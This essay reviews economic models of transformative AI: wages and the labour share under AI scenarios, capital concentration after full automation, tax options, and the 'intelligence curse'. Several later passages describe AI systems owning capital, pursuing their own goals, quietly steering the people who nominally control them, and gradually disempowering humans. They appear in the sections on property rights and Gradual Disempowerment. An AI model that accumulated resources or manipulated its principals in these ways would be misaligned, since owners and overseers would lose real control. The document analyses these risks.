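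That comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because GDP includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. The model's capital wears out at 5 percent a year, and the extreme scenario has 56 percent more of it, so replacement takes about 27 instead of 17. The gain after depreciation is therefore about 23, and compensating cognitive workers would use half of it. Owners' net income still doubles, from about 23 to 45.

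The model does not identify these owners, and its totals would be the same whoever they were. If cognitive workers as a group held about half of all capital, their investment income would make up for their lost pay without any transfer. But a junior programmer with no savings would still be worse off.

### Taxes, prices and votes

The government would need revenue to fund a transfer. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 25 percent of wages and 15 percent of owners' net income. It would then collect about 18.4 without AI and about 21.9 in the extreme scenario. Revenue rises by 19 percent while GDP rises by 32 percent. The extra 3.5 would cover less than a third of what cognitive workers lose. To cover the rest by taxing owners' income, the government would have to raise the rate on it from 15 to about 33 percent. If investors responded by supplying less capital, output and wages would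 end up below the figures in the table. Progressive income taxes would increase the shortfall, because wages shift from professionals and managers towards occupations that mostly pay less today.

Monopoly pricing would also reduce what workers get. Markets in the model are competitive, so firms sell at cost. In the extreme scenario, a contract review that costs $100 with a lawyer costs about $45 with AI, and competition brings the price down to $45. A company with no rivals could charge $99. The lawyer loses the work in both cases, but with a monopoly almost all of the saving goes to the AI company instead of customers. Other workers gain from AI largely because it makes things cheaper, so their real wages would rise less under a monopoly. GDP would probably be lower too, and the labour share would fall below 45 percent.

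Korinek and colleagues model a somewhat similar case, in which AI displaces many workers but saves little on each task, and capital is scarce. GDP ends up 7.2 percent higher, total wages fall by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of what GDP would be without AI, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the economy's gain. But at a monopoly price of $99, few firms would bother to switch to AI, which would slow the layoffs, and cheap open-weight models make such a price hard to sustain.

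The scenarios also leave out voters. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030, and the government does not respond. Workers could demand a response as early as the presidential election of November 2028. By then, on the scenario's own growth curves, AI does about 15 percent of the economy's tasks, more than it does in 2030 in the substantial scenario.

The effect of their anger depends on which policy they win. Licensing rules that kept AI out of legal or medical work would reduce GDP but raise cognitive wages and the labour share. Restrictions on building data centres could lower wages by making capital scarce. In the rerun with scarce capital, the average wage is 9.2 percent lower than without AI, while the return on capital rises to 10.3 percent. Opponents of data centres might therefore enrich the owners of existing ones, unless the shortage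 of computing power also slowed automation enough to save jobs. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* mentions opposition to data centres and demands for a pause among the political obstacles that the scenarios omit.

The model represents other institutions only as fixed numbers. One is the speed at which wages adjust, which is affected by union contracts, minimum wages and employment law. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, they would be 42 percent lower than without AI, and cognitive unemployment would be only 2.6 percent. If they adjusted very slowly, they would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, and unemployment would be 24 percent. Labour law could therefore determine whether AI mainly lowers cognitive workers' pay or puts them out of work. A user can represent a change in the law by changing the number, but the model does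 not include the politics that would lead a legislature to pass it.

The remaining omissions vary in how much they involve institutions:

- **Falling demand.** Unemployed people spend less, which can put other people out of work. The research firm Citrini built a crisis scenario on this feedback. Including it would raise unemployment and lower GDP, by an amount that depends on how the central bank and Congress reacted.
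- **Financial disruption.** A crash would make it harder to finance data centres, which would lower output and, if firms kept automating, wages.
- **Business cycles.** A boom or a recession could push the results either way, and might hide the early signs of which scenario is under way.
- **Fast robotics.** Robots would threaten the 33.6 percent wage gain outside cognitive work and lower the labour share further. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because of this.
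- **Catastrophic risk.** A large enough disaster would make all the other numbers irrelevant.

### The case for a narrow model

Korinek and colleagues present their scenarios as a way to compare assumptions, not as predictions. Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude and come from models that are hard to compare. With this model, an economist who expects a 2 percent gain and one who expects 30 percent can enter their assumptions in the same equations and see where they disagree. They might agree about how capable AI will be but disagree about how quickly firms will adopt it. Researchers can potentially measure both capability and adoption, but nobody has a good way to measure how a future Congress will react to unemployment.

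Scenarios that leave out policy responses also help governments design them. A government cannot tell how much unemployment insurance to prepare without an estimate of how many people would need it. *The Economics of Transformative AI* recommends using scenarios to stress-test existing institutions. McCrory told Axios that the scenarios are useful partly for planning, because people have some influence over which future happens.

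The same economists write about institutions elsewhere. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) warned of unprecedented concentration of income and discussed universal basic income, shared ownership of capital and new taxes. Anthropic has separately published proposals for the American government. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, they cover three levels of unemployment and include faster unemployment insurance and a government unit to analyse the labour market. Korinek and colleagues evidently know that politics matters and chose to leave it out of the model.

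This division of labour works well in the modest and substantial scenarios, where existing institutions have handled changes of that size. It works less well in the extreme scenario, where the proposed remedy is a transfer from people whose income has just doubled to people who have lost their jobs. The change that makes the transfer necessary also gives the first group more money to spend on preventing it. A policy paper that treats the transfer as a technical choice leaves this out, as does a model that ends before the transfer begins. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit has criticised economic models of advanced AI on related grounds, and the journalist Paul Mason has already used the scenarios in a socialist argument.

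Anthropic's role as publisher is a reason for some caution, though it is hard to tell which way any bias would run. Publicizing 18 percent unemployment among professionals would not help a company reassure the public, but a 32 percent gain in GDP might help it impress investors. The assumption that AI sells at cost is convenient for a company that sells AI, but it is also standard in this kind of economics.

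Eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Emi Nakamura, commented on a draft. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's web page where readers can try their own assumptions, says the reviewers did not have to endorse the conclusions. Several pointed out that AI could raise the return on capital and that wages could diverge between occupations, and the model now includes both effects. Other criticisms remain open. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, some considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. None of the criticisms Anthropic lists concerns ownership or political power.

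### Restrepo's long-run model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) assumes competitive markets and secure ownership indefinitely, which is a much bigger assumption than assuming them until 2030. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reviewed the Anthropic draft and has sat on the company's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

In Restrepo's model, AGI can do any work if it has enough computing power, or compute, and the supply of compute grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing unless there is more of it or its price rises without limit. Producing energy and doing science are likely examples. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, is supplementary, and the economy can grow without more of it. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, either alongside people or alone, but some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

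Wages then depend on what it would cost to replace a person with a machine. If the compute needed to do an accountant's job rents for $30 an hour, no employer will pay an accountant more than $30. In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is what a unit of compute produces. The labour share is H / (Q + H). When Q equals H the labour share is 50 percent, and when Q is 99 times H it is 1 percent. Since Q keeps growing and H does not, the share tends to zero.

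This could take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at 10^15 to 10^18. On those figures, compute would have to grow by a factor of 8,000 to 8 million to match the brains of 8 billion people.

Total wages nevertheless end up at least as high as before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. In a competitive economy, where output is already as high as it can be, they would not gain by leaving, so they must already earn at least that much. The argument holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land is scarce too, the workers would have to outbid data centres for it.

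Restrepo replies that the combined income from labour, land and other such resources would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." But people own land much less equally than they own their labour. When a data centre developer bids up the price of a field, the landlord gains and the tenant farmer may have to leave.

The model is similarly vague about compute, whose owners eventually receive almost all income. Restrepo does see distribution as a central issue, and suggests either paying a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land. Both would require a state strong enough to tax the owners or take over their assets. Restrepo also lists national security and policing as likely bottleneck work, so machines would eventually do much of the work of enforcing property rights and collecting taxes. The public's ability to claim a share would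 then depend partly on who controlled those machines, and the model makes no assumption about that.

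## Capital in the 22nd Century: who owns everything after full automation

In Restrepo's model, the owners of computing power end up receiving almost all income, but the model does not specify who they are. In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that unless governments redistribute heavily, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when machines take over the work, or to their heirs.

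Trammell and Patel's argument starts from Thomas Piketty's 2013 book on inequality. Piketty held that the rich save more of their income and earn better returns on it, so wealth gaps tend to widen from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

### Why accumulation has limited itself so far

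Accumulation by the rich has tended to lower the return on capital and raise wages. An owner with ten lorries and only one driver, for example, earns little from the extra lorries. Trammell and Patel compare capital to water in a desert. If the owners of oases all dig new ones until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that they earn less in total than before, and everyone else gets cheap water.

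Piketty believed that capital had been able to replace labour easily for centuries, which would mean that owners had faced no such limit. Trammell and Patel give several reasons to doubt this. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. By contrast, a firm with a hundred workers and a thousand equally productive robots that could replace them would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1 percent better as from making the workers 1 percent better. If capital had not needed workers, each new technology could also have raised the growth rate permanently, but the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady rate.

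Piketty's own evidence comes from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when capital was scarcer than before or since. If capital and labour were complements, capital's share of income should have risen, but it did not. Trammell and Patel suggest one possible explanation, which is that governments regulated capital unusually strictly at the time. If so, policy outweighed the effect of scarcity for decades.

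### What full automation changes

Full automation removes this limit, and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. In a note from January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that people might still have jobs after full automation, even very well-paid ones. They use "full automation" to mean only that machines can supply everything people value, or a close substitute for it, and that there are plenty of machines.

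Incomes then become as unequal as the ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

If everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Company shares should gain much more value, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is already over 0.9. In 2023 the richest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned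 6 percent, and the poorest half owned 1 percent. The gaps between these four groups alone give a Gini coefficient of 0.9, and differences within each group raise it further.

If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, inequality would stop rising at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people save at different rates, and without wages those differences compound.

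Suppose two families each own $1 million, earn 10 percent a year on it after inflation and have no other income. One saves half of what it earns and the other saves 80 percent, so their fortunes grow by 5 and 8 percent a year.

| | Start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family that saves 50% | $1 million | $11.5 million | $132 million |
| Family that saves 80% | $1 million | $46.9 million | $2.2 billion |
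| Ratio | 1 | 4.1 | 16.7 |

Both families become far richer. The thriftier one spends less at first, $20,000 a year against $50,000, but after 33 years it spends more than the other. In an economy that needed workers, saving on this scale would lower the return on capital and raise wages, which would help families without capital. Here the return stays at 10 percent, and a family that starts without capital still has none.

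Differences in returns have a similar effect. If two families both save 80 percent but one earns 10 percent and the other 8, the first is more than four times as rich after a century. Trammell and Patel expect such a gap because the fastest-growing companies increasingly stay private, and only large investors can buy into them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology, and if a few people owned nearly all the money, companies would have little reason to seek everyone else's savings. AI could narrow the gap by making companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

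Income gaps between countries would also widen. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing machines and know-how for an underused workforce. If workers no longer matter, each country's income depends on the capital it already has. Oil or minerals will help some poor countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own much of what poor countries have.

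The weakest part of the compounding argument is its assumption that someone will keep saving for a century. Heirs often spend what they inherit, and until now a family that did so could work its way back up. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to protect their fortunes with trusts that restrict what heirs can spend, and perhaps with AI systems, which people can bind to a policy more reliably than they can bind their heirs. Charitable foundations could grow this way too. American foundations must generally spend 5 percent of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

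### The case for a global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital or capital income is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They reject the main alternatives, including a tax on land and other natural resources. Nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it, but the tax cannot raise more than those resources earn.

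A consumption tax is a more serious alternative to a capital tax. In another note from January 2026, they accept that a flat consumption tax, with the proceeds shared equally, could redistribute income without discouraging saving. But ownership would still become more concentrated, and they want to limit the power that comes with ownership as well as differences in spending. Their claim that only a capital tax will do therefore depends on the aim of limiting that power, and a government that cared only about living standards would have more options.

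A capital tax would do more economic harm than it does now, because in an automated economy less saving means permanently slower growth. It would also need nearly every country to take part. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, so the investor leaves existing machines in place but puts all new investment in the other country. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade at a 5 percent return, or in less than a year at 100 percent. Moving capital is also easier when machines wear out or become obsolete quickly (AI chips lose about 30 percent of their value a year) and robot factories do not have to be near skilled workers.

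Today large countries can punish tax havens. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America. A haven full of self-replicating factories might be harder to threaten, since it could soon have a larger economy than the rest of the world combined.

This argument deserves credit for its detail about institutions, but it also shows how much the forecast relies on secure property. An owner who moves factories to a haven has to trust the haven's government not to seize them. If the haven did outgrow everyone else, no foreign court or army could force it to return seized factories, so some owners might prefer to pay a tax at home.

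### Two earlier views: frozen ranks and voters who tax

A year before Trammell and Patel, the blogger L Rudolf L argued that AI able to replace labour would make capital more important than ever. Rudolf's main concern was that people without money would lose the chance to change the world. Exceptional talent is currently hard to buy, because investors struggle to recognise it and the most talented people often care about something other than pay. This gives newcomers a chance. AI talent would be easier to buy, because anyone with enough chips could run copies of the best AI researcher or entrepreneur. A poor founder with a good idea would then have no advantage over a rich fund that could start hundreds of companies at once.

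Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* answers a version of this argument in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice and so earns the same return. Relative wealth then stays roughly where it was when labour lost its value. Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to keep widening. Which outcome is more likely depends on whether people save at different rates and whether small investors can buy into the best companies. The rich have historically saved more, and the trend towards private companies favours large investors, so widening seems more likely if property is secure and taxes stay low.

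Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt the prediction of permanent inequality. Some are that the problem might not arise, for example because AI kills everyone, and some are that it might not matter much, for example because the rich and the poor settle on different planets. Three of them bear directly on who owns what:

- **Large families.** Dividing a fortune among children has reduced many fortunes in the past. This would not be enough at high returns. At 8 percent growth a fortune multiplies tenfold in 30 years, so each of four children would still inherit two and a half times what their parent started with. Alexander also doubts that it will matter much, because some of the rich will have few children.
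- **Older and younger generations.** Suppose everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 and investments multiply a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half the payment has $25 million a year later. People who were alive at the start would be far richer than those born afterwards, whatever their original rank.
- **Taxes.** Voters who tolerate billionaires while the economy needs them may be less generous to immortal, unemployed ones. They could tax wealth until fortunes grow more slowly than the economy. Alexander calls this "pretty likely".

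The tax would work slowly. If the economy grows by 20 percent a year and a fortune by 19 percent after tax, the fortune's share of total wealth takes about 83 years to halve. During that time the United States would hold about twenty presidential elections, and the owners could try to repeal the tax after any of them. A heavier tax would work faster, but it would give the owners more reason to fight it or leave the country.

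Alexander also considers a future in which AI systems are good enough to rule people benevolently and gradually remove inequality themselves. He is not optimistic, because AI companies and governments each want the systems to obey them. His point also applies to private fortunes, since legal title to machines may not be worth much if the machines obey someone else in an emergency.

### Whether property rights would survive

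In all three of these accounts, the rich stay rich by default because the law goes on recognising their property. In February 2026 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit criticised economists for treating that as a safe assumption. He pointed out that a property right is often, in practice, a row in a database that a state or company runs. It has value because the state can identify rule-breakers and has both the force and the will to stop them. Communist, colonial and despotic governments have shown that a legal owner can lose everything when the people in power change their minds.

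Changing this assumption changes the forecast in different ways, depending on who gains control.

If a government takes over the machines, private fortunes stop mattering and control of the government matters instead. The result could be equal incomes or a dictatorship. In either case, investors would learn little about their future from the return on shares.

AI systems might also become owners. Standard economics traces value back to people, who own firms and consume what the firms make. Kulveit argues that if AI systems own capital and spend it on their own goals, economists should probably count that spending as consumption too. A commenter on *Capital in the 22nd Century*, who had co-written a paper on how AI could gradually disempower people, expected the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. The commenter reasoned that new kinds of assets would appear too quickly for index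 funds to include them, and that AI systems would have the best information about them. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, income to autonomous AI has the same effect on a country's residents as income to foreign owners. Inequality among people might fall as their part of the economy shrank.

Ownership could also continue in name only. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AI to five-year-olds dealing with adults, who can change a child's wishes just by pointing things out. A billionaire who makes every decision on an AI adviser's recommendation may own a fortune without really controlling it.

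Kulveit raises two further problems about who counts as an owner or competitor. Markets need separate participants, but AI systems can copy themselves, merge or run as thousands of instances, so it is unclear how many competitors they count as. Firms have boundaries because managing some work internally is cheaper than buying it on the market. AI may make both much cheaper, so firms could become larger, smaller or harder to define. These problems weaken Trammell and Patel's forecast less than insecure property does. If two AI companies merged completely, their shareholders could still own the combined company.

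### Ten assumptions at 60 percent each

Kulveit uses a calculation to show the danger of unstated assumptions. Suppose a forecast depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, and any wrong one would overturn the conclusion. The chance that all ten hold is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. Kulveit cites Trammell and Patel's essay as an example of economic writing with this problem, and has put the chance that its central assumptions hold at about one in a hundred.

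Multiplying is correct if the assumptions are independent, or if each 60 percent is the chance that an assumption holds given that the previous ones do. But many assumptions about AI and institutions are likely to hold or fail together. Suppose the present legal order has a 50 percent chance of surviving. If it survives, each of the ten assumptions has a 95 percent chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 25 percent chance. Each assumption still has a 60 percent chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is about 30 percent, fifty times the figure from multiplying.

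The assumptions must also all be necessary. Trammell and Patel's prediction that a few rich families will own almost everything depends on property rights surviving. Their warning that most people will own almost nothing could also come true if a dictator or the AI systems owned everything. An argument for spreading ownership early would therefore still hold if several of the assumptions behind the prediction failed.

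One reader told Kulveit that Trammell needed only a disclaimer that the forecast assumes successful alignment and the survival of law and markets. Kulveit replied that AI can be aligned with someone without benefiting people in general. He imagined a philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AI systems in charge because they are more reliable than human trustees, and has the foundation reinvest everything it earns. The systems do what the founder asked, nobody breaks the law, and no person receives the income. This is a good objection, particularly because Trammell and Patel predict that slow-spending foundations will own more and more.

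Kulveit accepts that economists can work with a narrow model if they state its limits. Trammell and Patel do say they are exploring what follows from Piketty's model, not trying to include every consideration about AGI. They also discuss robot armies that could suppress a revolt, and ways that democracy might end. But the essay also advises readers how to invest if they want their heirs to own a share of the future, which only makes sense if the property assumption is likely to hold.

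### Which taxes would still raise money

Redistribution requires revenue, and most governments now get much of theirs from wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate how this changes as the labour share falls. In their model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of national output, is

R = s / (1 + εs)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when the tax takes more of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when labour receives 60 percent of income, and less than 10 percent when labour receives 10 percent. American taxes of all kinds come to about 25 percent of output. On these numbers, a tax on wages alone could no longer raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29 percent, even at a tax rate of nearly 90 percent.

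As long as people still do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. For example, if a 50 percent tax raises the price of $100 worth of goods to $150, everyone's savings buy a third less. The tax does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. Replacing all existing American taxes would require a rate of about 37.5 percent.

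However, people who spend little pay little consumption tax. After 20 years, the thriftier family in the earlier example owns 76 percent more than the other but spends 30 percent less, so it would pay 30 percent less tax. It pays more later, once its spending overtakes the other family's, but it controls the larger fortune the whole time. This is why Trammell and Patel do not want to rely on a consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood put it first because they are mainly concerned with what people can consume.

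In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems produce most of the output and use much of it for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more data centres. A consumption tax would not cover that output, so governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree. Taking more now gives people more to consume but leaves a smaller tree for later. In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent. If capital worth 100 grew to 120 in a year, a 4 percent tax would take 4.8 and leave 115.2 to grow. With a different assumption about how willing people are to wait, the best rate is about 11 percent.

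Economic rents, such as income from land, radio spectrum or a monopoly, are a good target for taxes in both stages, because taxing them does not discourage production. Taxes on robots and computing power are less useful at first, since they make production more expensive, but they become important in the second stage. By contrast, *Redistributive Policies* suggests that a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, would raise less and less as AI software became abundant and most income went to the owners of scarce hardware.

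The second stage depends on the large political assumption that AI systems that own all the capital and decide how to use it will still pay whatever tax the government sets. The government would need enforcement that the systems could not block or buy off. The 4 percent rate is therefore how much people should take if the government can collect the tax.

### Who would control the capital

Trammell returned to redistribution in June 2026 with *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026). The paper leaves aside how governments raise the money and ranks the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. Each proposal also depends on someone's continued cooperation, as the last column shows.

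| Proposal | What citizens get | Whose cooperation they need |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | Generous owners |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | A government willing and able to tax the owners |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A share of the dividends from capital the state owns | A government that keeps paying out the dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares and usually votes | Courts that protect small shareholders |
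| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus a device that can shut down particular machines | Companies that do not disable the devices |

Trammell and Ho illustrate the principle with an extreme case, kill switches that would let citizens shut off machines much as workers can now go on strike. They acknowledge that the risks are immense.

Trammell and Ho partly answer the worry that payments would stop once people were no longer useful. Rich countries already make large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, including many elderly and disabled people. Such a system can sustain itself because rich taxpayers support courts that punish anyone who cheats, and each knows that the same courts would punish them. But the comparison is imperfect, because most taxpayers expect to grow old and nearly all have elderly relatives, whereas the owner of a robot company does not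 expect to become an unemployed programmer. Pensioners also vote in countries that still need workers. Trammell and Ho say people might understandably want a stronger guarantee.

People who receive a basic income, unlike those who own capital, depend on governments to decide how fast their payments rise. Suppose a basic income starts at 20 percent of output and rises by 15 percent a year while the economy grows by 20 percent. After 20 years, each payment is 16 times as large, but total payments have fallen to 8.5 percent of output. Few recipients would protest, since they would be getting richer every year. *Redistributive Policies* predicts that capital owners would lobby for such slower increases. Giving people shares would avoid the problem because dividends rise with profits, but only if people could not sell the shares. Otherwise, poor families might soon have none left.

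Broad share ownership would also give rich and poor a common interest in secure property. A government that cancelled citizens' shares would frighten every other shareholder. But shares that nobody can sell would form a separate legal class, which a parliament could cancel while leaving everyone else's shares alone.

### Who could enact these policies

A majority of American voters would gain from almost any of these policies, since half of households own only 1 percent of public shares. Yet Alexander notes that prominent American politicians have campaigned for a wealth tax and lost, and he doubts that people worried about AI could add much to their efforts. Voters may become more interested in these policies when they lose their jobs, but the owners will also be richer by then.

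Voters in most other countries have even less influence, because the companies and data centres are elsewhere. *Redistributive Policies* describes one proposal in which companies would contribute to a public capital fund in proportion to their sales in a country, so moving factories abroad would not reduce what they owed. This would give a country some leverage as long as companies wanted its customers. If those customers had no wages and depended on the fund for spending money, the companies might decide the market was not worth the contribution.

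Governments have more power before the machines exist. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, countries cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them and distribute the revenue as a citizens' dividend. Because companies would pay before they built anything, the charge would be harder to avoid than a later tax on profits. A sovereign wealth fund can also buy shares early, while they are cheap. Korinek and Lockwood recommend such funds partly as insurance, because the fund earns little if AI falls short of expectations and a great deal if it transforms the economy.

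Private contracts could serve some of the same purpose. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns at 100 times their money, and any further profit would go to its nonprofit arm. Alexander considered this about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, and was alarmed when OpenAI announced plans for a new structure that might remove the cap. The company had made the promise before investors had much at stake, and they wanted to get rid of the cap once it seemed it might matter.

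If governments do not act early, people will need another source of power once their labour loses its value. Trammell and Patel suggest that this might be the ability to cause destruction, since technology may let many people do great harm even when production does not need them. Society would have to design a safe way to share that power, much as people go to the gym now that work no longer keeps them fit. The commenter on their essay replied that engineered viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a state facing such threats would have a reason to restrict its population. The commenter seems right, because a threat that mainly endangers other citizens is a poor way to make the owners of robots share their income, and the owners would also have the best surveillance and defences.

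## The Intelligence Curse and Gradual Disempowerment: whether markets and states would still need people

Every plan for sharing capital after full automation needs the cooperation of someone powerful, such as a government, a court or the owners themselves. Two works give reasons to expect less of that cooperation. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies have looked after ordinary people largely because they needed those people's work and taxes, and that AI will remove the need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to culture, and argues that even the people who own and run the machines could lose control.

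In both arguments, institutions cause the danger. Companies cut costs, governments look for revenue, officials want faster administration, and people end up with little say. Neither argument depends on an intelligence explosion or a hostile AI. In AI 2027, by contrast, most institutions are too slow to matter.

### How people could lose their value to employers and governments

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine begin with the example of a large company where an AI system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee costs. The company first stops hiring juniors, which upsets few existing staff. Layoffs come later, often after a recession or a bad quarter. As the systems improve, the company cuts middle managers and then executives, until a few boards run companies with no human employees. A company that refuses loses business to its rivals. Regulation,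 unions, cautious managers and jobs that depend on personal contact could slow the process, and it would take much longer in some industries than in software.

Governments face similar incentives. According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations look after people because people bring them money or can threaten their hold on power. Public education illustrates the financial motive. Suppose that schooling one child costs the state $150,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $1 million. At a tax rate of 25 percent, the state gets back $250,000, a gain of $100,000. If AI reduces the extra earnings to $200,000, the state gets back only $50,000 and loses $100,000. Many parents would still want a human teacher, but the state would no longer have a financial reason to pay for one.

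The government would get its money from companies instead. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine would take a much higher share as a sign that the curse had begun. Cafés and marketing firms would lose business as their customers lost their wages, while landlords and energy companies could prosper by selling to AI companies. A country that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind countries that let those companies reinvest the money.

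### The evidence from oil and mining states

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxes on its people. Many such countries have grown slowly and stayed poor and undemocratic, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil still needs some workers and eventually runs out.

One of Drago and Laine's examples is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. In 2024, 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. This is weak evidence about incentives, because untapped minerals produce no revenue and Congo's wars would have impoverished it anyway. By Drago and Laine's figures, mining supplies about a third of Congo's government revenue and oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's. The two governments depend on a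 resource to nearly the same degree, so that dependence can't explain why their results are so different.

Drago and Laine take a better comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who fear a revolt spend their oil money on schools and clinics, while rulers who feel safe keep it. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion.

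Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so the comparison suggests that being able to threaten a government can protect people even when their economic value does not. Drago and Laine doubt that this would help against a government with advanced AI. Surveillance could expose a revolt early, and drones could defeat it. A ruler who had bought people off could also go back to repression.

Norway avoided the curse without a revolt. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway already had a stable democracy, an honest bureaucracy and a critical press when it found oil, which is why the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden hesitates to recommend it as a model. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with relatively strong democracies did not.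 Norway is also an incomplete test because about 70 percent of its government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and its economy still needs Norwegian workers.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo questioned whether the resource curse exists. Earlier studies had mostly compared oil-rich countries with oil-poor ones over a few decades. Such comparisons can mislead, because weak institutions might both keep a country undemocratic and stop it from developing industries other than oil. Haber and Menaldo built much longer historical series and followed each country over time. They found that countries did not tend to become less democratic as they relied more on resources, and in many of their tests greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

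Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did begin to hinder democracy after the 1970s, because the governments of oil-producing countries then captured much of the profit that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the danger from AI depends on how its profits reach the state. A government that owns the one important AI company looks much more like the government of an oil state than one that taxes hundreds of competing companies and still has to keep many people satisfied. This is a problem for proposals to pay citizens from a large public stake in AI, because the stake would give the state the kind of income that is supposed to make it neglect them.

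Oil states sell to foreigners who earn wages, but AI companies would have no such customers if wages disappeared everywhere. Drago and Laine reply that the owners would have projects of their own, such as colonising Mars or protecting their position, and could trade land, energy and computing power with one another.

### Remedies that need time

Drago and Laine want society to prevent AI catastrophes, spread AI widely and strengthen democracy. They begin with catastrophes because a government that fears engineered pandemics or rogue AI will want to put AI under central control, which would bring on the intelligence curse. Defences such as screening DNA orders and disinfecting indoor air would weaken the case for central control.

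They would spread AI through tools that help workers rather than agents that replace them, and through models that small firms and individuals can adapt and run themselves. They would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Their democratic reforms include tighter rules on campaign finance and corruption, faster courts, and perhaps a constitutional duty to meet people's basic needs.

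Drago and Laine's preference for AI tools that help workers is hard to reconcile with their account of companies. If firms that keep unnecessary staff lose to their rivals, companies will buy tools for their workers only while that is cheaper than replacing them. Drago and Laine accept that this remedy is temporary, but hope it will give more people time to acquire skills, data and a share in the AI economy before their labour loses its value.

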